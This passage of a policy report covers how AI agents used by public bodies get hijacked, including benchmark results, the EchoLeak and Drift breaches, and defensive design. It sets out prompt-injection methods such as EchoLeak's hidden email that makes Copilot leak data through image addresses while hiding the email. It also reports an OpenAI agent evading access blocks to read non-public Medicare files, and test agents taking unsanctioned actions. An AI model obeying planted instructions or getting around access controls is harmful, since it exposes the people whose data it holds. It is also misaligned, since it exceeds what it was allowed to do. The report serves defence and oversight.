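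Existing federal security rules do not fill the gap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST, that the main catalogue of federal security controls assumes an agency can attribute each action to a specific actor. That becomes difficult when agents start other agents. Federal agencies were already using agents in early 2026, but NIST had not finished the additional controls it was preparing for them.

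### Many untracked agents, or one platform for every ministry

The Pentagon and the UAE have more in common than you would expect from the numbers. The Pentagon's agents are mostly small, but they all run on one website and on models from three companies. The UAE's FedAI will be a single platform, but ministries will presumably run many agents on it. The clearer difference is that almost anyone in the Pentagon can create an agent, while the UAE is starting from a central plan.

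Letting staff build their own agents has advantages. Reyes knows which part of her job is tedious, and a central office might never have thought of it. The damage from a compromise can also be limited, because an attacker who hijacks her agent gets only maintenance reports and spare parts, unless she lent it her login. But if one agent in a thousand can open a folder it should not, half a million agents include 500 with this fault, and without a registry nobody knows which ones. A hidden instruction in a file that a popular agent reads could also affect thousands of users in a week.

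A registry would help the Pentagon remove a supplier's products as well as deal with attacks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems after a dispute over limits on military use. A federal judge ruled in August that the department's actions were illegal, according to Vincent. An order to remove one company's models would be hard to carry out across several hundred thousand agents without a record of which model each one used.

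A shared platform makes agents much easier to track, because one team can keep the registry, read the logs and stop an agent in any ministry, including small ministries that could not afford their own security team. But a failure in the platform affects every ministry. Foreign attackers once used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for US government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). If a single key signed the tokens for every agent on FedAI, someone who stole it could act as any agent in any ministry.

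Sharing agents carries a similar risk. In February a security company found 824 harmful add-ons among about 10,700 on ClawHub, a public marketplace for agents, according to FDD. A government library should be far safer, because officials can check what goes into it. But a harmful component that passed the check would reach every ministry that adopted it.

The identity service could also break down. If half of government work depended on it, officials would have to process applications by hand that day, and some would be doing it for the first time. The Minnesota water systems coped because their staff could still run the pumps manually.

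Responsibility is hard to assign in both arrangements. If Reyes's agent orders 400 tyres, responsibility could lie with Reyes, who built it; her superiors, who pressed staff to use the tool; CDAO, which is responsible for the platform; or Google, which supplied the software. Blaming her alone would be unfair if the platform let her give the agent unlimited ordering rights without a warning. In the UAE, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the federal programme, but a resident who wrongly loses a licence needs an office that can find the log entry and reverse the decision. The government has said it will judge ministries partly by how quickly they adopt agents, which could lead them to build the agents before a route for complaints.

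The best arrangement is probably a central registry and a central power to stop agents, with separate signing keys and data permissions for each ministry. This takes more work, and a weak ministry might guard its key badly, but a stolen key would expose only that ministry. The UAE can still design FedAI this way because the platform is new. The Pentagon would first have to find owners for several hundred thousand existing agents. It could start by suspending any agent that nobody has used for 60 days, which, judging by the April figures, would probably remove a large share of them without anyone noticing.

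## Tests of how often AI agents can be hijacked

Researchers measure how easily an outsider could take over an AI agent by attacking agents in simulated inboxes, offices and bank accounts and counting how often the attacks work. In the main public test, about one attempt in 500 succeeded against the most resistant model of July 2026, and other leading models did much worse. The one-in-500 rate is far lower than the rates of early 2025, but it is still too high for an agent that reads thousands of documents from strangers and could do serious damage if hijacked.

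### The US government's tests of January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran some of the first government tests. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, encounters data containing an instruction to do something else. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the planted task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time.

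The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so an attack could not score well merely by fitting one task. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, which they were not designed for. Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% rate was mostly a result of outdated attacks.

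CAISI also compared five planted tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was emailing the user's five largest files to an attacker, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each one 25 times. These averages count the harmless email and the ransom equally. Downloading and running a malicious program most deserved attention, because it succeeded often and would let an attacker do almost anything afterwards.

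### Two public contests

Because a small team can think of only so many attacks, the security company Gray Swan opened its testing to the public, with prize money and support from the UK institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first large contest, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model for every type of behaviour that the contest targeted. One participant got a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records.

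Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper reports 12.7% because it calculates the rate per user session. Attacks that arrived through outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. With these models, an agent that read incoming post was much easier to hijack than one that only chatted with visitors.

A second contest, in late 2025, dealt only with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them, or 3.2%. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user a final answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A planted message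 makes the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, which still looks normal to the user.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, over about 12,000 attempts, to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, over about 19,600. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

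The attackers were also limited to one message each and could not respond to what the agent did. VentureBeat cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get a model to break its own rules) rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. Jailbreaking is a different attack from hijacking, but someone who phones an agent like Norfolk's can also keep talking to it.

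Buying a more capable model does not reliably reduce the risk of hijacking. In the second contest, the correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and the rate of successful attacks against it was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trained its models seemed to matter more than capability.

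CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that in the centre's own evaluation, DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In some cases they sent phishing emails or gave away login details. This matters for Futian and Shenzhen's water utility, which both use DeepSeek. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, but the contest supports its finding to some extent, because DeepSeek V3.1 was hijacked at least once in every scenario it faced. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked.

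### Rates in 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the second contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest against agent software that companies sell, which should be a more realistic test than a simulated office.

AI developers now report results on a benchmark that grew out of these contests. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 tests, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

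| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains. On a prompt injection benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

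Anthropic published this comparison and came first in it, so some caution is sensible. Gray Swan built the benchmark, but Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models. A developer that trains on those attacks could improve more on this benchmark than against new attacks from outsiders. Still, OpenAI's own results suggest a weakness in the same area. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came through the chat, and failed more often when it came through tools and outside content.

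Google's models have also become harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 45% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. According to VentureBeat's comparison in early 2026, Anthropic published success rates for up to 200 attempts, which help show how a model withstands a persistent attacker, but Google and OpenAI did not do so for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. A public body can ask for those figures before it signs a contract.

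Some results are lower still. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, reports a success rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on a benchmark built from the 2025 contest, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the rate stayed close to zero after 100 attempts. But people wrote that benchmark's attacks in spring 2025 for older models. New attacks written for the model being tested can raise the rate sharply, as CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows.

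### How a small rate adds up

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each hijacking attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, one-twentieth of Opus 5's single-attempt rate, the probability of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts would be about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63).

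In the formula, n is the number of attacks, not the number of documents. The imaginary benefits office receives 10,000 letters in a working week. If one letter in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, the office faces two attacks a day, or 500 in a working year. If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, the office again has a 63% chance of at least one hijacking within the year. At 0.01%, that chance falls to about 5%, so better models are worth having even if their hijacking rate never reaches zero.

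The formula also shows how little a test proves when every attack fails. If the true success rate is 3/n, all n attempts will fail about 5% of the time. An office that tries 300 attacks without a success can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. To have the same confidence that it is below 0.01%, the office would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones often aren't, and repetition sometimes helps the attacker less than predicted. At CAISI's average success rate of 57% per attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, but the measured figure was 80%. This is probably because the 57% was an average over tasks of very different difficulty. For example, if attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four of five tasks and never on the fifth, the average would be 57%. After 25 attempts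 it would reach 80% and rise no further, because repetition wouldn't help with the fifth task.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. The formula would have predicted 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have overestimated the risk from a hundred attempts, but relying on the 4.7% alone would have greatly underestimated it.

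Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because attackers learn. In the second contest, successes against most models grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, but successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply once participants had found templates that worked widely. One group of 63 almost identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

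An attacker can also pay for access to a commercial model, try hundreds of attacks on it and send the office only the one that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. In the worst case, then, the office gets one letter with an even chance of hijacking its agent, and the 0.2% no longer describes its risk. Limiting how many documents a person may submit would not stop this attacker. The attacker would still have to guess how the office had set up its agent, but that may not be much of an obstacle, because CAISI's attacks worked well in unfamiliar environments.

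If every ministry on a platform like FedAI ran its agents on the same model, a letter that hijacked an agent in one ministry would probably hijack agents in several others on the same day.

### Lowering the rate or limiting the damage

Training and filters lower p. In training, a developer exposes the model to many attacks and rewards it for carrying on with its real task. A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or what the agent is about to do. In tests of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 0%, but The Decoder notes that this holds only with an extra feature switched on. The feature scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

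Several layers of defence are better than one, though they help less if the same cleverly worded letter gets past all of them. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which new attacks easily defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

Other defences leave p as it is and restrict what a hijacked agent can do. In the benefits office, this could work as follows:

1. The agent starts with permission to read the post, open a file and change a payment.
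2. It opens a letter, and the software around the model records that the agent has now read text from a stranger.
3. The software withdraws the payment tool for the rest of that task.
4. The agent enters the new rent on the fixed form described earlier, and an official or the second agent makes the change.

A hijacked agent can still request a payment, but the software blocks it. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because some attacks work on many models. According to a US government notice in the Federal Register (2026), organisations have begun to use these designs, along with least privilege.

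If the imaginary office faces 500 attacks a year and 0.2% succeed, it should expect an average of one hijacking a year, which could expose all 400,000 files. A model ten times more resistant would reduce the average exposure to 40,000 files a year, while least privilege would reduce it to one file a year, even with the old model.

Restricting the agent helps much less when the harmful action is part of its job. The contest organisers chose actions close to the agent's real task, such as marking an email as read, and an agent that sorts email needs that tool. Similarly, a hidden sentence could change Futian's permit recommendations even if the software withdrew every other tool.

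### What the defences cost

Filters stop some legitimate work along with the attacks. Suppose the office's filter catches 90% of hidden instructions and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate letters. On an average day, it would stop about two attacks and 20 legitimate letters, and someone would have to read all of them. An official who finds ten or eleven legitimate letters for every attack may soon stop checking carefully.

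Anthropic has published a measurement of how much a related kind of filter lowers performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters against people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, and lost those points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. This shows that a filter can interfere with legitimate work it was not meant to block. However, these filters target users with bad intentions, not instructions planted by a third party, so a filter against hijacking could affect performance quite differently.

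Filters can also switch a task to a different model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards intervene. A public body should therefore ask for the fallback model's hijacking rate too.

How much work a restrictive design leaves to officials depends on how much of it fits on a fixed form. If 70% of the benefits office's letters fit, the agent can deal with 1,400 a day and officials handle the other 600. The office could estimate this share from last year's letters before it buys anything.

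### What the benchmarks leave out for public bodies

The contest scenarios came mostly from shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software development. They don't provide a hijacking rate for benefits letters or permit applications. The review by Rystrøm and colleagues found no agent benchmark that met all its public-sector criteria, which suggests that a suitable test won't be available soon.

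The researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of leading conferences for papers about language models, agents and benchmarks. Removing duplicates left 1,312 papers, although they give the number as 1,304 elsewhere. A language model then labelled the papers against the criteria. To check its labels, two researchers labelled each of 54 papers by hand, and the team revised its definitions over three rounds.

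Only 20.7% of the papers reported what an agent costs to run, 1.9% reported a measure of fairness between groups, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks covered both a whole process and work specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that labelling errors are unlikely to have hidden a suitable benchmark, because the language model was generally more likely than the human labellers to mark a criterion as met. That is true of some criteria, but the model marked only 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, against 23.5% for the humans, so it may have missed a few. The main finding probably still holds, because so few papers reported both cost and fairness.

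The criteria did not include resistance to attack. The researchers considered adding robustness but found that papers' definitions of it varied too much. A benchmark could therefore meet all the criteria without including any attempt to hijack the agent.

It is also unclear how often an official would notice a hijacking. In the second contest, an automated judge decided whether the agent's answer concealed the attack, so the contest did not test whether a tired caseworker would notice it. A public body could run the kind of test suggested for Futian's guardians, adding hidden instructions to copies of old letters and recording how often the agent obeyed them and how often anyone noticed.

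## What one compromised agent can expose: EchoLeak and the Salesloft Drift breach

Two security failures in 2025 show how much a single compromise of an ordinary commercial product can expose. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, would have let an outsider extract an organisation's internal documents by sending one email. There is no sign that anyone exploited it before Microsoft fixed it. In the Salesloft Drift breach, thieves stole the access tokens of an AI chat service and, without needing to trick a language model, used them to copy data from the customer databases of hundreds of organisations.

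### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs that companies and public bodies use. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. According to United Nations University, the search can cover emails, stored files, shared documents and Teams conversations. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so it had much less freedom to act than the agent in the imaginary benefits office.

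Researchers at the company Aim Security found that three conditions together made theft possible:

1. Copilot read text from strangers, because anyone can email an employee.
2. While answering the same question, it could also read the employee's private files.
3. Data had a way out. The window that displayed the answer loaded images from the web automatically, and the web address of an image can contain data.

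An attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Days later, the employee would ask Copilot about, say, a project budget, and Copilot would fetch the email along with the internal documents. It would then follow the instructions and put confidential details into an image address. When the employee's computer requested the image, the details would go to the attacker. The instructions would also tell Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would see at most a broken image. This is called a "zero-click" attack, but the employee does have to ask a question that brings up the email, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*.

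The researchers found a gap in Microsoft's defence at each stage: the filter for planted instructions, the filter that removed outside links, and the list of approved web addresses.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and then repaired the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss says that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because the problem was new to Microsoft's teams. A public body that used Copilot in those months could not have known about the flaw or repaired it, and could only have limited what Copilot was able to read.

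Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the theft they describe was a demonstration by researchers on a product in everyday use. Microsoft says it knows of no attack on customers. It was well placed to check because the final request would have passed through one of its own services, but the assurance still depends on Microsoft's word.

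### Removing one of the three conditions

The attack fails if any one of the conditions is missing. Microsoft reportedly added options that keep outside messages away from Copilot. They give strong protection to a team that works mainly on internal documents, but would be no use to the benefits office, whose agent has to read claimants' letters.

Narrowing an employee's access to private files doesn't prevent the attack, but it reduces what an attacker can take, because Copilot can read whatever the employee can read. An attack on a caseworker with access to 50 files can expose those 50, while an attack on a manager who still has access to an old shared drive can expose everything on it, including forgotten documents.

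Blocking the routes by which an agent can send data out is often the easiest protection, but it is easy to miss one. In the benefits office, the reply to the claimant is such a route, because a hijacked agent could include another claimant's address in it. Having a separate program fill in a letter template, using only the recipient's own file, would remove most of that risk.

Other products have had the same weakness. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research function, which searches the web and can read a user's Gmail. The stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's network might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Gruss had warned in June 2025 that Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, might be vulnerable too. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), the company Capsule Security reported in April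 2026 that attackers could use public forms to extract company data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both suppliers issued patches, but a public body that takes applications through online forms should expect more flaws of this kind.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer questions from potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company that had more than 5,000 customer companies in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Many of these companies had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce, a much larger software company, and some had connected it to their email. Drift held an access token for each connection.

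| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and explores the company's systems |
| By early August | The intruder enters Drift's cloud systems and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copies data from customers' Salesforce databases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
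| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores its connection with Salesloft |

The August dates come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). The earlier steps come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, which quotes Salesloft's summary of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's security firm. The September date comes from SecurityWeek.

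FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, called this an "AI supply chain attack" in its *Cybersecurity Alert*. The name is fair in that an AI product held the tokens, but the language model played no part in the theft. Nobody sent the chatbot a hidden instruction, so a model that resisted every such instruction would not have prevented it. The thieves could have done the same with tokens held by a calendar program. Hijacking rates therefore measure only part of the risk that a public body takes on when it connects an AI service to its records.

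Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number that lost data may be lower. A public list, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, names 31 companies, many of them security firms, and no public bodies. But 31 is less than 5% of 700, so the rest could well include public bodies.

A public body that didn't use Drift could still have been exposed if a supplier kept the body's support requests in an affected database, where the thieves could have read them. FINRA knew that several suppliers to its member firms were affected and notified the firms that used them. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Widespread Data Theft Campaign Targeting Salesforce via Salesloft Drift Integrations* (2025) alerted organisations on 3 September, two weeks after the tokens stopped working.

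### What limited the damage

The thieves mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems, and searched the copied records for them. Customers sometimes put these in support requests, so a token for one database could give access to several other systems, including ones that Drift had never connected to.

How much each company lost depended largely on what it had stored in the connected system. Dynatrace did not keep support requests in Salesforce, so the thieves got only business contact details. HackerOne, which handles reports of security flaws, said that strict separation of its data had kept the thieves from reaching those reports. At Elastic the thieves could read one mailbox, and a small number of its emails contained passwords or keys that might still have worked. These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reason to understate their losses. But the pattern makes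 sense, because a stolen token gives access only to data in the system it connects to.

Larsen and colleagues advise companies to limit how long a session lasts, so that a stolen token soon stops working. Short-lived tokens would have given only limited protection here, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The thieves still had access ten days after the first known theft. Expiry works much better if the refresh token is valid only from the supplier's own machines, or if the customer has to renew the connection regularly.

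Token expiry barely helps against a hijacked agent. When its token runs out, the agent requests another, and the identity service issues one because the agent is genuine. The office would have to tie each token to one task, as with the token that opens only the file of the claimant whose letter has arrived.

### When the logs look legitimate

The Drift thieves' software connected under unusual names, and some of the connections came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The thieves deleted the records of their searches, but the underlying logs survived, so companies could check them for these signs afterwards.

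A hijacked agent leaves fewer traces because it works from its usual machine and its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance of May 2026, illustrates this with the procurement agent described earlier, which an attacker uses to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection. Other agents also rely on the procurement agent's output. If one of them pays invoices, it may treat a false approval as proof that somebody checked the invoice.

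As with the order for 400 tyres, the log entries are accurate, so a reviewer needs to compare them with something the agent cannot influence, such as the order an official signed or the bank details on last year's invoices. The guidance recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs, and giving agents no write access to those logs.

It also shows how a compromise can spread. In another scenario, an organisation has an agent that sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its permissions. An attacker who takes over the component can use the agent's account functions, because the system checked authority only at the start. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle bills and refunds.

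Segmentation means dividing systems so that access to one does not give access to the next. It would stop the attacker at the first agent, but every barrier also slows legitimate work. The benefits office would have to decide, for example, whether the agent that reads letters needs a direct connection to the one that makes payments.

### Speed, permission and detection time

Suppose the benefits office has let its agent change claimants' bank details. The following figures are invented. The agent can make 600 changes an hour, the staff take six hours to notice a hijacking, and each claimant is due a payment of £400 that goes out immediately. The money that reaches the wrong accounts is:

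changes per hour × hours until detection × amount per payment

The loss is 600 × 6 × £400, or £1.44 million. If the agent had no permission to change bank details, the first number would be zero, so there would be no loss.

| Safeguard | Changes before the agent stops | Money misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | £1,440,000 |
| Staff notice after one hour | 600 | £240,000 |
| At most 50 changes an hour | 300 | £120,000 |
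| At most 50 changes a day | 50 | £20,000 |

The daily cap limits the damage more than a sixfold improvement in detection would, and it is probably easier to achieve. It also works when the logs look legitimate, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The payments system has to enforce the cap, though, because a hijacked agent could ignore an instruction to make no more than 50 changes.

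A cap that is too low will delay honest claimants. If 80 of them report a new bank account on an average day, the agent can process 50 and officials have to do the other 30. At three minutes each, that takes officials an hour and a half, which seems worthwhile to reduce a possible loss by more than £1.4 million.

An attacker who knows about the cap can stay under it. Fifty changes a day for 20 working days would misdirect £400,000, and if the office pays monthly, many victims would not miss their money for weeks. The office could shorten this delay by texting the claimant's existing phone number whenever her bank details change. A separate program should send the text, since a hijacked agent could fail to send it.

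The office could also wait two days before paying into a new account. If staff still noticed the hijacking within six hours, they could reverse all 3,600 changes before any money was sent. But a claimant who has closed her old account would have to wait for money she may need that day, so the office might delay only large payments or those that follow unusual changes.

Theft of data can be much faster. In one query published by Larsen and colleagues, the Drift thieves requested up to 10,000 support cases at once. At that rate, 40 queries would cover all 400,000 of the office's claimants. A six-hour detection time would be far too long, so the office needs to cap how many files the agent can open as well as how many it can change.

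### What an office can undo

The £20,000 loss is mostly reversible for the claimants because the office can pay them again, though a £400 repayment may not cover late rent fees or repair relations with a landlord. If the bank cannot recover the money, the public bears the cost.

An office can also reverse a deletion if it has a backup that the agent could not reach. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's backups along with its database, so a backup under the same permissions offers little protection. Physical harm, such as harm at a water plant, may be impossible to reverse.

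Disclosure is permanent too, but its effects vary a great deal. An office can replace a stolen password in minutes but has no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis. If a woman is hiding from a violent former husband and he learns her address from her benefits file, she may have to move.

The joint guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and by whether anyone can reverse them. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. A person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

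A benefits office should probably require approval for bulk access to files before it does so for payments, though payments might seem the natural place to start because they involve money and auditors look at them. Fifty misdirected payments cost £20,000 and cause some distress, while 10,000 disclosed files could harm people in ways the office would never learn about. Requiring approval for every file would be absurd, but a threshold of, say, 200 files in an hour would rarely interrupt normal work.

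### Has anyone hijacked a public body's own agent?

A brief search of English-language and Brazilian sources found no confirmed case of an outsider hijacking a public body's AI agent. Help Net Security cites examples from a Center for Internet Security report on AI in US state governments, but these are demonstrations and problems in commercial products. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute comes closer because a public body was running the agents, though no outsider had manipulated them. During tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions, some against real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

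Brazilian courts have dealt with attempts to manipulate AI systems through hidden prompts. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding a command in a petition. The command was meant for Galileu, an AI system that helps the court with its documents, as the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) reports. The fine was 10% of the value of the case, or about 84,250 reais, according to OAB/MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar association. The same month a São Paulo judge demanded an explanation for hidden instructions in another petition, as the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026) mentions. In July a court in Bahia sanctioned a lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court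 AI System* (2026).

These attempts failed, and they targeted a system that assists with documents and has no reported power to act on a case. They do show that people with something to gain will try to manipulate a public body's AI, even when they have to sign the document containing the attack. Successful attempts would be much harder to count. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the council that oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, warns that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has shaped it.

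The lack of a confirmed hijacking is therefore better evidence against obvious harms than against hidden ones. If an agent had sent thousands of benefit payments to the wrong accounts, the claimants would have complained and the press would probably have heard. But a slanted summary or the secret copying of some files could go unnoticed for years. The CNJ recommends that courts separate hidden text from the visible document before the model reads it, and keep the hidden text with a record of where it came from. This protects the model from the crudest attacks and would also let the courts count how often people try them.

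## The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent belonged to OpenAI, not the government, and there is no sign that an outsider had manipulated it. It was researching medical spending, and when the website blocked some of its requests, it got around the blocks and read non-public files. The intrusion seems to have done little damage, but Services Australia did not notice it, and OpenAI took at least 29 days after finding out to tell the agency.

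### From a research question to a press conference

OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregate figures.

The most detailed record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. The times below are for eastern Australia. Other accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

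| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | Nobody at the agency yet |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
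| 14 September | The agency's security chief gives colleagues a "heads-up" | Its technology executives |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and reports it | The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

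The agency's security team had known about the breach for eight days when the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of it. The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by then, but it is unclear whether Altman knew.

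### What the agent reached

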